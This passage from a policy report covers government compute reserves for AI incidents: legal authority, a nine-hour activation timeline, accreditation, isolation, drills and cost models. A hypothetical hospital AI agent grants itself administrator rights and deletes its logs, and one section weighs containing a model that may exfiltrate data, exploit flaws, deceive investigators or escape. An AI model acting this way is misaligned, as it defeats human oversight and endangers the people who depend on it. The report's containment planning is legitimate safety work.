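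Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The energy projects of 2026 support this claim. But taking the power away would not stop officials from pressuring companies informally, as the Mythos dispute shows, and informal pressure requires no findings, has no time limit and does not protect other customers. Rules written in advance at least establish who decides and for how long, and a court can check whether officials followed them.

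A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would tighten those rules. It would extend the law to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with 180-day extensions if the president reports to Congress. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026.

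Requiring a declared emergency is reasonable when the government takes 3,200 chips from paying customers, but far too strict when it borrows eight to check a suspicion. The requirement may also restrain presidents less than it appears to, because they often declare national emergencies and keep them in force for years. One over foreign cyberattacks dates from 2015. A better rule for AI incidents would let a named official take a single server for a few days. For thousands of chips, it would require a new declaration and a published account of who lost service.

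## From activation to a running system

A government that has signed every agreement beforehand could probably get from the first phone call to a useful test result in about nine hours. Without those agreements it could take months, with hardly any of that time spent on computing. Copying a large model takes minutes, but official approval to run one has often taken more than a year.

### Nine hours on a Tuesday

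Suppose a hospital group reports at 09:00 on a Tuesday that its AI booking agent has given itself administrator rights and deleted part of its activity log. Sixty other hospitals use the same agent. The government has the standby contract drafted earlier, the work is not secret, and the developer has already prepared its software for the provider's chips. There seems to be no published record of a timed activation like this, so the times are estimates.

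| Time | Step | Likely longest delay without preparation | Can the government remove it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | Officials approve the system for government data | Up to 18 months or more | Yes |
| 09:00–09:30 | The head of the AI testing body activates stages 1 and 2 | Days of argument over who is in charge | Yes |
| 09:30 | The agency commits the money | Days or weeks waiting for the finance ministry | Yes |
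| 09:30–09:45 | The provider stops its own research on eight chips | Days of dispute over whose work stops | Yes |
| 09:45–10:30 | The provider wipes and isolates the server | A day or more to find every network connection | Mostly |
| 10:30–13:30 | The developer releases the weights and the team loads them | Weeks of negotiation | Partly, since the developer may still object |
| 13:30 | Investigators log in | Weeks for ordinary checks, months for security clearances | Yes, except for experts nobody thought of |
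| 13:30–17:00 | The team finishes a copy of the booking system | Days of skilled work | Partly |
| 17:00–18:00 | The team runs about 30 short tests | Many hours if the fault appears only in long tasks | No |

The response can begin only when the report reaches somebody who can act on it, which may be long after the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email sat in a public mailbox for almost 36 hours. A telephone line with someone on duty would prevent that delay, but the person on duty also needs to know whom to call. The American Security Project points out that no US federal agency is responsible for leading a national response when someone attacks data centres. Responsibility for a misbehaving AI booking agent would be even harder to assign, because health, cybersecurity and commerce officials could all claim the case or all decline it.

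Funding delays should be the easiest to remove. At the late-November price, the first eight chips cost under $2,000 a day and all 320 cost about $73,000. A standing fund of $3 million would pay for stage 2 for nearly six weeks, and the government could argue later about whether the developer should repay it.

The provider should give its research jobs about ten minutes' warning before stopping them, so that they can save their progress and researchers lose a few minutes of work instead of hours. A training run for a trillion-parameter model might have to save 16,000 GB, which takes about five minutes on storage that writes 50 GB a second.

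The provider then has to erase the previous user's data. An accelerator's memory empties when the power is cut, but disks keep their contents. If the provider routinely encrypts its disks, it can make everything on them unreadable within seconds by deleting the key. Staff also reinstall the server's software from a trusted copy, including the firmware (the small programs built into each component).

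Isolating the server can take longer, because it usually has at least two network connections, one for customers' data and another that the provider uses to start, update and monitor the machine. A provider that has mapped both for the designated servers can close them in minutes. After the emergency, staff have to wipe everything again before ordinary customers return. Disks that have held secret data usually can't go back to those customers, so the government should expect to buy them.

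At the throughput estimated earlier, eight B200s can run about 33 tests of one million tokens each in an hour. Thirty runs give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run in ten. By 09:30 on Wednesday the provider should have delivered all 320 chips, and the team could finish 3,000 short tests before noon. Those tests would probably reveal a one-in-1,000 fault, if it shows up in tasks that short.

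### Moving the model

The time needed to send a model over a network is:

$$\text{seconds} = \frac{\text{gigabytes} \times 8}{\text{gigabits per second}}$$

A 1,000 GB model takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a link of 10 gigabits per second. It takes 27 minutes at half that speed and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. A three-month approval takes nearly 10,000 times as long as the 13-minute transfer.

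The team should bring the weights into the data centre only once and then copy them from server to server, because links inside the data centre are much faster than the 10-gigabit link into it. The 320 chips in stage 2 would fill 40 servers, and if each server fetched its own copy over that link, the transfers would take almost nine hours. Before loading the weights, the team computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with the developer's, in case somebody has altered the weights on the way.

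A courier is a reasonable alternative. Delivering the disk by a two-hour drive transfers the data at the equivalent of 1.1 gigabits per second, without using a public network. In May 2025, OpenAI staff brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

The rest of that project was slower. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the agreement with OpenAI on 30 January, about four months before the briefcases arrived. In August, almost three months after they arrived, it announced that o3 was running on Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The journey can't have taken more than a day or two of those seven months, though people would surely work faster in an emergency than on a planned project like this one.

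Venado is also the closest real case of a government taking a shared AI machine away from other users for secret work. Vox reports that moving it to the secure network cut off some research projects, and that this was one big reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers. The laboratory had always intended the move, so its researchers had far more warning than users would get in an emergency.

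Every transfer also creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to better protect model weights. A developer would probably release the weights faster if the government had agreed beforehand where the copy would be kept, who could use it and when the team would delete it.

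The hospital's own data takes up much less space but may cause more legal trouble, because the agent's logs contain patients' names. Investigators can usually use records of invented patients instead, if someone prepares them before the emergency.

### How long accreditation takes

In the United States, cloud services for unclassified federal work go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which collects evidence about each service's security. An official at each agency then decides whether the service is secure enough for a particular use and, if so, signs an "authority to operate".

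FedRAMP has become much faster. In mid-2024 authorisations took over a year on average, according to GSA (2025), the General Services Administration, which houses the programme. By September 2025 FedRAMP (2025) had cut its final review to under 30 days. That is only the last stage, though. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, estimates that even large companies could need 12 to 18 months or more to get an agency's approval under the older process. (Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which sells help with it.)

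A new, largely automated certification route opened on 31 August 2026 for services of low and moderate sensitivity. Its first full certificate at the moderate level came 59 days later. Providers that want to handle the most sensitive unclassified data must still use the older route.

The Pentagon requires Impact Level 6 approval for secret work. According to a Reuters story in ARY News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, newer AI companies said in May 2026 that getting onto secret and top-secret networks now took less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. A model may still be unavailable after approval. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) reports that some of the eight firms were still finalising contracts and that the Pentagon gave no date for when their models would be available.

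Approval for one level of secrecy doesn't carry over to the next, either. Microsoft (2025) says its Azure OpenAI service was approved for sensitive unclassified work in September 2024 and for work classified as secret in February 2025. Even approval for unclassified work can be slow. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, only after months of security testing.

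A government could save most of this time by approving the host system in advance. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks on secure platforms and cloud services run by Palantir and AWS, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic still went through 18 months of vetting, so the host's approval has to cover new models too.

This is easier to justify for an emergency system than for an ordinary one. Officials normally ask whether they can trust the software, but the investigators already suspect that they can't. Officials could instead approve a sealed server for any model, assuming the model is hostile, and limit each use to 30 days. They have approved sealed equipment before; Palmer (2025) announced that Google's air-gapped appliance had gained approval for secret data. That appliance may be too small for a trillion-parameter model, but officials could assess a rack of eight large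 accelerators in a similar way.

The approval also has to allow the work investigators need to do. An official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect other programs to its models. Investigators could hardly reproduce an agent's behaviour under those restrictions.

Their own test software will also need approval, and it will change often. The US Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, might be a good model. Companies can submit code for automated security checks that the Army hopes will take minutes, while the usual process "often stretches on for months" (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

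### Physical and software separation

Physical separation gives protected work its own machines and network, often in its own building. With software separation, customers share equipment and software keeps their work apart. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, American rules for secret cloud computing require providers to physically separate secret work from customers outside the federal government, while federal customers need at least software separation from one another. US citizens with security clearances operate Microsoft's cloud for secret work.

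| Measure | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machines and network | Other customers and attackers on the internet | Dishonest staff or an infected update |
| Software separation | Other customers' mistakes and most of their attacks | A flaw in the software that keeps customers apart |
| Encrypted processing on the chip | Provider staff or other programs reading the data | Shutdown by the provider, or tampering with the machine |

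Encrypted processing, which engineers call confidential computing, starts with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip uses this key to sign a report on its identity and firmware. The customer checks the report before sending the chip the key that decrypts the data. The data travel to the chip encrypted. The chip decrypts them internally to do the calculations, and its hardware stops the rest of the server from reading them.

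This could also make developers more willing to release their weights. A developer could send the encrypted file months before any incident and hand over the key only after confirming the identity of the designated chips. However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated some protections of this kind.

Carroll's proposal to run secret work in commercial data centres depends on software controls separating that work from other customers' well enough. American rules already accept such controls between federal agencies, so the disagreement is mainly about who else uses the same cloud. Federal agencies share a secret cloud with other agencies whose staff are vetted, while a commercial cloud is open to any paying customer, which could include a foreign intelligence service. AI has also made it easier to search for flaws in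 the separating software, as GPT-6.2 Astra's success in AISI's hardest test suggests.

Software separation in a commercial cloud is therefore probably not enough to protect secrets that must last for decades, such as the names of agents. A commercial cloud might be acceptable for a few days' work on material that will soon be out of date, if the government uses encrypted processing and rents whole servers so that no one else's programs run on the same machines. Most incident work would involve no state secrets, so ordinary commercial security with these additions should be enough.

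### A model that may act against its operators

Encryption is little help if the danger is the model itself. It doesn't stop the model from sending data out, and because it keeps outsiders from looking in, it may prevent the provider from noticing. Software separation is also a weak barrier, because the most worrying models are good at finding flaws in software.

Physical separation is safer, and for this purpose it can be cheap. The team can disconnect a rack in an ordinary data centre from every outside network, without a special building or cleared staff. It should give the model no real passwords, record the model's activity on a separate machine, and be able to cut the power without using any system the model can reach. People should inspect anything that leaves the rack before anyone runs it on another computer. They should also check the model's explanations of its own behaviour, which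 may be deceptive.

A classified cloud could be a particularly bad place for such a test. Microsoft's secret cloud connects directly to the network the US military uses for secret information. This is convenient for ordinary users, but a hostile agent that escaped its enclosure there would be among the government's secrets. A model that is both dangerous and secret needs a machine that is approved for secret information and connected to no network, like the one proposed for CAISI+.

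### Triggers and end dates

Some governments have begun to name AI in their emergency plans. China's national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness, uses loss of control as one of its three scenarios. These categories are useful for planning but too broad to serve as activation triggers.

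The triggers should instead describe things that someone can see or confirm within an hour:

| Stage | Examples of a trigger | Ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 8 accelerators | An agent gets past an access control, or a developer reports that one has | 5 days |
| 2: 320 accelerators | Testers reproduce dangerous behaviour, or essential services are using the suspect agent | 30 days |
| 3: 3,200 accelerators | Attackers use AI to break into several utilities, or an essential AI service stops with no working substitute | 30 days |

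A low threshold for stage 1 is affordable. Eight B200s cost about $9,100 for five days, so even 50 false alarms a year would cost less than one week of stage 2.

Early action matters because a reserve is much less useful once a model has escaped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing in resilience immediately, to limit what an AI could attack. Activating a reserve during an incident could not make up for neglecting that investment.

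Each stage should end automatically unless the responsible official gives written reasons for extending it. The contract allows at most two extensions. When a stage ends, the team should delete the weights, close its accounts and return the chips. If the team still needs the chips for research, it can apply for computer time like everyone else.

### Drills that run a real model

Government exercises for AI incidents have so far mostly been discussions. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working through a simulated attack involving an AI system.

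A second exercise tried out a draft guide to working together in such incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the goals of both exercises, which concerned sharing information, companies' response procedures and gaps in their plans. These are worth testing because investigators can't examine a model until somebody tells them about it. But neither exercise's goals included loading a model, clearing a machine or moving a workload.

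RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials after a sudden development in advanced AI. They test the decision at the start of the timeline. The 2024 exercise for the pooled reserve was also a discussion, so none of these exercises appears to have involved moving a real workload.

The Pentagon has moved real AI workloads between suppliers, though not as a drill. Vincent reports that by 10 September 2026 it had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, and had finished moving Maven months earlier. The 180-day deadline set in March had passed nine days before, although a court had temporarily blocked the ban in the meantime. Six months is discouragingly long for an emergency replacement, but the Pentagon could keep using Claude during the move and had little reason to rush.

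A useful drill would begin with an unannounced phone call and end when the team has a correct answer about a model it has not seen before. The organisers could train an open-weight model to misbehave under some harmless condition and keep that condition secret. The team would have to activate the contract, get the chips, load the model and find the fault. An observer would record the time at each step so that the organisers could tell whether the provider, the developer or the finance department caused any delay.

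One drill a year should use a leading company's closed model, because a drill with an open-weight model would not test the negotiation over weights. Another should take place at night or on a public holiday, with the usual official unavailable. Using the chips for a day or two would cost little, so the main expense would be the time of scarce specialists. Each year the government should publish how many hours the drills took to produce a first result, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. Even if the first drill takes three weeks, it would be useful to learn that before signing a contract for more chips.

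## Cost and reliability compared

At late-2026 prices, a standby contract for 1,000 accelerators would probably cost less than half as much per year as an owned reserve that researchers use between emergencies. But the contract is more likely to fail when the government calls on it, so the better choice depends on how much damage a failure would do. No government seems to have tested either arrangement in an AI incident. The best evidence on how they fail comes from COVID-19, when the United States relied on a stockpile it owned and on a factory it paid to stay ready.

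### Masks and ventilators

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's store of medicines and equipment for health emergencies. It distributed 85.1 million N95 masks in the 2009 flu pandemic, according to the National Academies' *The Nation's Medical Countermeasure Stockpile* (2016). CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* puts the number at over 98 million. In 2009 the manufacturers' trade group urged "immediate action" to restock, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, but the government never replaced most of the masks. Fortune (2020) reported that the stockpile had about 13 million N95s when COVID-19 arrived. The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020 and could not expect large deliveries until the end of April.

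The shortage came mostly from ordinary budget decisions. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), explains that the stockpile's budget had stayed roughly flat since 2002 while its job grew from bioterrorism to include pandemics and hurricanes. Its managers gave priority to products with no commercial market and bought less of anything hospitals could normally buy themselves. *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023) notes that smallpox and anthrax took about three-quarters of its spending on supplies unrelated to COVID-19 between 2015 and 2021. This was a reasonable way to spend a small budget, but it left too few masks when every state and hospital needed them at once, and some hospitals bought protective equipment from paint stores and beauty salons.

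The warehouse staff did well. In two weeks in March 2020, they shipped about 90% of the stock that was useful against COVID-19. But the planning above them had broken down. The group that advised on what to buy did not meet between 2018 and 2020. A national exercise in August 2019 had predicted a shortage of protective equipment, but the report on it came out in January 2020, too late to act on.

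The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 ventilators in the federal stockpile were unavailable because the maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. A dispute over the new contract kept the next company from starting until late January. The government had about 10,000 others ready to send, so roughly 17% of the total were unavailable. Every stockpiled ventilator is now serviced every year, according to ASPR's *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*, although the manufacturers recommend servicing only every two years.

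Officials then bought too many ventilators. In April 2020 they signed contracts for more than 187,000 new machines to be delivered by the end of the year, and later cancelled some of them. MedTech Dive reported that 30,700 of the cancelled machines were from Philips. The purchase looks wasteful now, but nobody knew in April how many patients would need a ventilator, and a patient could die without one.

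### A vaccine factory on retainer

On 24 May 2020 the US government awarded Emergent BioSolutions, which had a factory in Baltimore, a $628 million contract to support production of two COVID-19 vaccines. The company had to keep its "reserved capacities in a state of readiness", according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The government was therefore paying for the right to use a factory, much as it would pay for the right to use chips under a retainer.

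Officials had reason to know the factory was not ready, because two federal agencies had inspected it in April, before the award, and found poorly trained staff and weak protection against contamination. The government made the award anyway, and in July it added $30 million to reserve more capacity. Emergent reported in March 2021 that it had contaminated millions of doses, and production stopped for several months. Investigators later learned that employees had removed warning tags from some containers just before an inspection.

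By August 2022, 525 million doses had been wasted, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions Rendered 135* (2022). The government paid Emergent $330 million before ending the contract in November 2021. It did not ask for a refund of what it had paid before the contamination, because regulators had cleared some of the vaccine. In all, they released more than 180 million doses, about a quarter of the known total. Emergent also signed the contract during the emergency, when officials had little time to look for a better factory. A government that signs a contract outside an emergency can be more selective.

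### South Korea's test approvals

South Korea's most useful preparation was a rule change. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, it created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had only four confirmed COVID-19 cases, health officials met some 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station and promised quick approval for a working test. They approved the first test on 4 February.

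No stockpile could have done this, because nobody can make a test for a virus before it appears. The approval route cost far less than a warehouse, but it depended on companies that already knew how to make such tests and on officials who remembered MERS well enough to act after four cases.

### What carries over to chips

The masks show how easily a legislature forgets a reserve once the emergency is over. Chips need replacing too, though because of age rather than use. The ventilator failure is a closer parallel, because a server can become useless if a software licence expires or nobody renews a maintenance contract.

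A partial failure matters less with chips than with ventilators, at least for testing a model, because tests can run more slowly but a patient who needed a ventilator couldn't wait for one. If 17% of the chips don't work, a week of tests takes about eight and a half days.

The mistake a government would most easily repeat is buying less of what the market normally sells. The reason to pay for a reserve is that an AI incident might happen when accelerators are hard to rent. A finance ministry will still question the expense, because anyone can rent them from a cloud company in an ordinary week. Kuiken and Gottron describe a compromise in which vendors manage some of the medical stock, to reduce the cost of replacing expired supplies. A standby contract is similar because the cloud company keeps the chips in use and up to date.

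Emergent's failure rate probably doesn't apply to standby computing. Vaccine production uses living cells, and a fault may not show until the company has made millions of doses, whereas a government can find out within hours whether 320 chips will run a test model. But a government could also ignore warnings about a computing contract, just as it still paid Emergent after inspectors had found the problems. Making part of the retainer depend on passing a drill would make such a warning harder to ignore.

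South Korea's example suits accreditation best, since approving a sealed server in advance costs little whichever kind of reserve the government chooses.

### What chips cost in late 2026

The price of an hour on the same chip can more than double depending on how the customer buys it. EconoTimes gives transaction and advertised prices for the H100. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists prices for prepaid blocks that Amazon guarantees for fixed dates, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, has a newer H100 block price. For the B200, CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) quotes an index from the data company Ornn.

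| Chip | Kind of price | Date in 2026 | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Actual transactions | Mid-October | 2.74 |
| H100 | Median advertised price | Mid-October | 3.53 |
| H100 | Amazon's prepaid blocks | October | 5.97 |
| B200 | Ornn index | Early December | 8.92 |
| B200 | Implied price used in the earlier estimates | Late November | 9.52 |
| B200 | Amazon's prepaid blocks | Before the October update | 12.36 |
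| B200 | Amazon's prepaid blocks, US government regions | Before the October update | 12.87 |

Amazon's block price is the best public guide to a surge price, because it is the price of guaranteed chips at short notice. The B200 figure may be a little low by now, since the H100's block price rose 15%, from $5.19 to $5.97, between the two lists.

Prices also changed a lot during the year. Tunguz, a technology investor, reported that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. By early December it was $8.92. Renting 1,000 chips for 30 days would have cost $1.7 million at the early March price and $6.4 million at the December price. Another company's index already put the B200 at about $5 in March, so the true rise may have been smaller. SemiAnalysis, which sells its own index of chip rents, complains that very few are well constructed.

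*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip and token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026, and CFi.CN says that chip rents rose while token prices fell. An agency that could replace a withdrawn model by buying tokens from another developer would therefore have fared better on price than one that needed its own chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also points to some spare capacity, citing brokers who say that AI start-ups have been quietly trying to pass on servers they had committed to rent.

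### The yearly cost of each reserve

An owned reserve costs whatever the chips cost, minus the value of the ordinary work they do. A standby contract costs the retainer, plus the surge bill in years when the government activates it. Each also has a chance of failing to deliver, which the government should count as a cost:

$$\text{owned} = 8{,}760\,N c\,(1 - v) + a f_o L$$

$$\text{standby} = 8{,}760\,N r k + a\,N H s + a f_s L$$

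Here $N$ is the number of chips, $c$ is the hourly cost of an owned chip, and $v$ is the share of that cost recovered through ordinary use. $r$ is the provider's ordinary hourly rent, and $k$ is the retainer as a share of that rent. $a$ is the chance of activation in a year, $H$ is the length of the call-up in hours, and $s$ is the surge price. $f_o$ is the chance that an owned reserve fails when called, $f_s$ is the same chance for a standby contract, and $L$ is the loss that follows a failure.

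This comparison uses illustrative figures for a reserve of 1,000 chips. An owned chip costs $2 an hour, and research use recovers 70% of that. A cloud provider normally rents a chip for $3 an hour, charges a retainer of 10% of that rate to keep it on standby, and charges $4.50 an hour during a call-up. Each year there is a 20% chance of one 30-day call-up. Before counting failures, the expected annual cost is $5.26 million for the owned reserve and $3.28 million for the standby contract.

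Now suppose that the standby contract fails 30% of the time and the owned reserve 5%. Owning becomes the better choice once the extra failures cost more than the $1.98 million it adds to the bill:

$$L > \frac{5.26 - 3.28}{0.2 \times (0.30 - 0.05)} \approx \$40 \text{ million}$$

Current prices change the result a lot. The next table keeps the same percentages but updates the prices, using the price of Amazon's blocks as the surge price. In the H100 row and the first B200 row, the cost of an owned chip equals the market rent, because the government gives up that rent by not renting the chip out.

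| Prices | Owned, per year | Standby, per year | Owning wins if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | $5.3 million | $3.3 million | $40 million |
| H100, October 2026 | $7.2 million | $3.3 million | $79 million |
| B200, owned chips at market rent | $25.0 million | $10.1 million | $298 million |
| B200, owned chips at purchase and running cost | $7.9 million | $10.1 million | Any amount |

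The last row is based on CFi.CN's claim that at current rents a cloud company recovers the cost of its B200s in about nine months. Nine months at $8.92 an hour is about $58,600 per chip, or $1.67 an hour if the chip works for four years. Adding an assumed $1.33 for electricity, the building, repairs and staff brings the cost to $3 an hour, about a third of the rent. On that basis, owning is cheaper even if neither reserve ever fails.

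But the gap between $3 and $9.52 exists because chips are scarce now, and a government that orders chips today may wait 18 months or more for a building to put them in. If rents fell to $3 by then and surge prices fell in proportion, the standby contract would cost $3.2 million a year, while the owned reserve would still cost $7.9 million. Buying chips because rents are high is a bet on the chip market. A government could reasonably make that bet for its scientists, but the bet has little to do with emergencies. The rest of the comparison therefore uses the $25.0 million figure unless the cost of buying matters.

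When both sides use the same rent, the result depends mostly on the share of the rent that research recovers and the share charged as a retainer, and nobody has measured either. The owned reserve loses the 30% of the rent that research doesn't recover, while the standby contract carries a 10% retainer. The two would cost the same if research recovered 88% of the rent, or if the provider asked for a 28% retainer. The provider might ask for that much, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current rate to lock in future supply. The provider's loss should be much smaller than 28%, because its other customers would lose the chips for 30 days every five years on average, but in a tight market it can charge more than its costs.

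The model also makes two small simplifications that favour owning. It omits the research lost during a call-up, which would add about $1 million a year to the cost of the owned reserve, and it includes the surge bill even when the provider fails to deliver, which adds about $0.5 million to the cost of the standby contract.

### What a failure costs

$L$ is only the damage that working chips would have prevented, which may be much less than the incident's total damage. In the Medicare breach, $L$ was close to zero until the government learned of the breach. If a developer refuses to hand over a model's weights, neither kind of reserve helps, so that failure also doesn't affect the comparison.

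A week's delay in fixing one hospital group's booking agent might cost a few million dollars in postponed appointments, so the standby contract is clearly better in that case. For a country that produces $3 trillion a year, $298 million is about 3.6% of one day's output. A failure of the AI systems behind payments or electricity could easily cost that much in a day, but extra chips would reduce the loss only if they brought the service back sooner.

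The threshold also depends on how often emergencies happen. Owning is better only above $1.3 billion if the yearly chance of activation is 5% instead of 20%, and above $98 million if the chance is 50%. Nobody knows how often AI incidents will require a thousand chips, and this uncertainty matters more than the difference between any two price indices.

The failure rates are also guesses. If the owned reserve failed 17% of the time, like the stockpile's ventilators, the threshold would rise to about $573 million. A more reliable standby contract would also raise the threshold. Two one-day drills a year with 320 chips would cost about $146,000 in rent. If they cut the contract's failure rate from 30% to 15%, they would save an expected $9 million a year, assuming each failure costs $300 million.

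### How large a reserve should be

Economists have a standard rule for choosing a quantity before knowing the demand, named after a newspaper seller who has to order the morning's papers without knowing how many people will want one. Under the newsvendor rule, the seller compares the cost of being one paper short with the cost of having one left over. The best order $Q$ satisfies:

$$P(\text{demand} \le Q) = \frac{\text{shortage cost}}{\text{shortage cost} + \text{idle cost}}$$

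Adding one more chip to a reserve of $Q$ chips avoids the shortage cost if demand exceeds $Q$, and otherwise adds the idle cost. Adding chips is worthwhile until those two expected costs are equal. If a missing chip costs nine times as much as an idle one, the fraction is 9/10, and the reserve should be large enough to meet demand in 90% of cases.

This rule should be applied to all years, including those without an emergency, because the government pays the retainer every year. Suppose that 55% of emergencies need 8 chips, 25% need 32, 12% need 320, 6% need 3,200 and 2% need 10,500. The sizes come from the earlier estimates, and the percentages are invented. If only emergencies are counted, a nine-to-one ratio seems to justify a reserve of 320 chips, which covers 92% of them. But 80% of years have no emergency, so 8 chips are enough in 91% of all years.

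Both counts are legitimate if the costs match them. Someone who counts emergencies has to include all the quiet years of retainers between one emergency and the next. The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to ask how much damage each enlargement would have to prevent, in the emergencies that need it, to pay for its retainer of about $8,300 per chip:

| Enlarging the reserve to | Emergencies covered | Years covered | Damage the extra chips must prevent |
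|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 55% | 91% | $0.3 million |
| 32 chips | 80% | 96% | $2.2 million |
| 320 chips | 92% | 98.4% | $60 million |
| 3,200 chips | 98% | 99.6% | $1.5 billion |
| 10,500 chips | 100% | 100% | $15 billion |

The first 32 chips are easy to justify. Going from 32 to 320 makes sense for a country that can imagine an emergency in which the extra chips would make a $60 million difference. Going from 320 to 3,200 makes sense only if the extra chips alone would prevent $1.5 billion of damage. Such an emergency is possible, but a government should be able to describe it before paying $24 million a year to prepare for it. These figures leave out the surge bill, which is small compared with the larger amounts.

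The rule assumes that every missing chip does the same harm. This is roughly true when a service is withdrawn, because half the chips can handle half the queries. Testing a misbehaving model with half the chips takes twice as long, and whether the delay matters depends on what the model can do in the meantime. The rule also explains the ventilator orders of 2020. It is right to order more than will probably be needed when a shortage would kill people and a surplus would only waste money, so the cancelled contracts don't show that officials chose badly.

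### When everyone needs chips at once

In a local incident, a government that is short of chips can usually rent more on the day. Even at twice Amazon's block price, a 30-day emergency would cost only about $8,900 more per chip than at the normal price, compared with about $8,300 for a year's retainer. Avoiding that extra cost would not by itself justify a reserve unless emergencies came almost every year. The case for paying in advance therefore rests mostly on incidents in which nobody can find chips at any price.

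The market has already had milder rushes. According to Tunguz, the B200's price has jumped with or just after every major model release since September 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on chips in spring 2026, when H100 rents rose 40%, and attributed it to demand for Claude, growing use of open-weight models and newly funded AI companies. These rises took weeks, but the withdrawal of a popular model could cause a similar rise within a day or two.

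A provider is most likely to fail to deliver during such a rush. If the contract's failure rate doubles to 60% and the surge price doubles to $24.71, owning 1,000 B200s is the better choice once a failure costs more than $119 million, down from $298 million.

An owned reserve does not fully avoid this problem, because the health ministry, the tax office and the power regulator may all ask for the same 1,000 chips on the same morning. But they all belong to one government, which can decide between them without going to court.

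### When hardware ages faster

The estimate of $3 an hour for an owned B200 spreads its purchase price over four years. If new models stopped running on it after two, the cost would rise to $4.67 an hour, and the yearly cost of the owned reserve would rise from $7.9 million to $12.3 million. The standby contract, at $10.1 million, would then be cheaper, and owning would be the better choice only if a failure cost more than $43 million. Ageing chips might also be less useful to researchers. If their work recovered only half the cost, the threshold would be $207 million.

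So far, many older chips have kept their market value well. In an example on Amazon's price page, an H100 in a prepaid block cost $3.93 an hour in March 2025, a third less than in October 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group more than doubled, to $5.45. The chips on offer changed over the period, so these are not prices for exactly the same goods.

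An old chip may be worth less in an emergency than its rental price suggests, because it may not run the newest models. If a standby contract requires new hardware, the provider bears the risk of its chips becoming outdated and will want a higher retainer.

### A small owned core with standby behind it

A government can also own the chips it would need first and contract for the rest. Suppose it owns 128 chips, the smallest number proposed for CAISI+, and puts the other 872 under a standby contract. At the market rent, this costs $12.0 million a year, only $1.9 million more than contracting for all 1,000.

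The core is useful because the first chips do more than their share of the work. Investigators with 128 B200s can find a one-in-100 fault whatever the provider does. Suppose that this prevents half of the loss, that the other half depends on the contract, and that the two fail independently, with the contract able to stand in if the core fails. The expected yearly costs, including failures, are then:

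| Loss if the whole reserve fails | All owned | All standby | 128 owned, 872 standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $25.1 million | $10.7 million | $12.3 million |
| $100 million | $26.0 million | $16.1 million | $15.2 million |
| $300 million | $28.0 million | $28.1 million | $21.5 million |
| $1 billion | $35.0 million | $70.1 million | $43.5 million |

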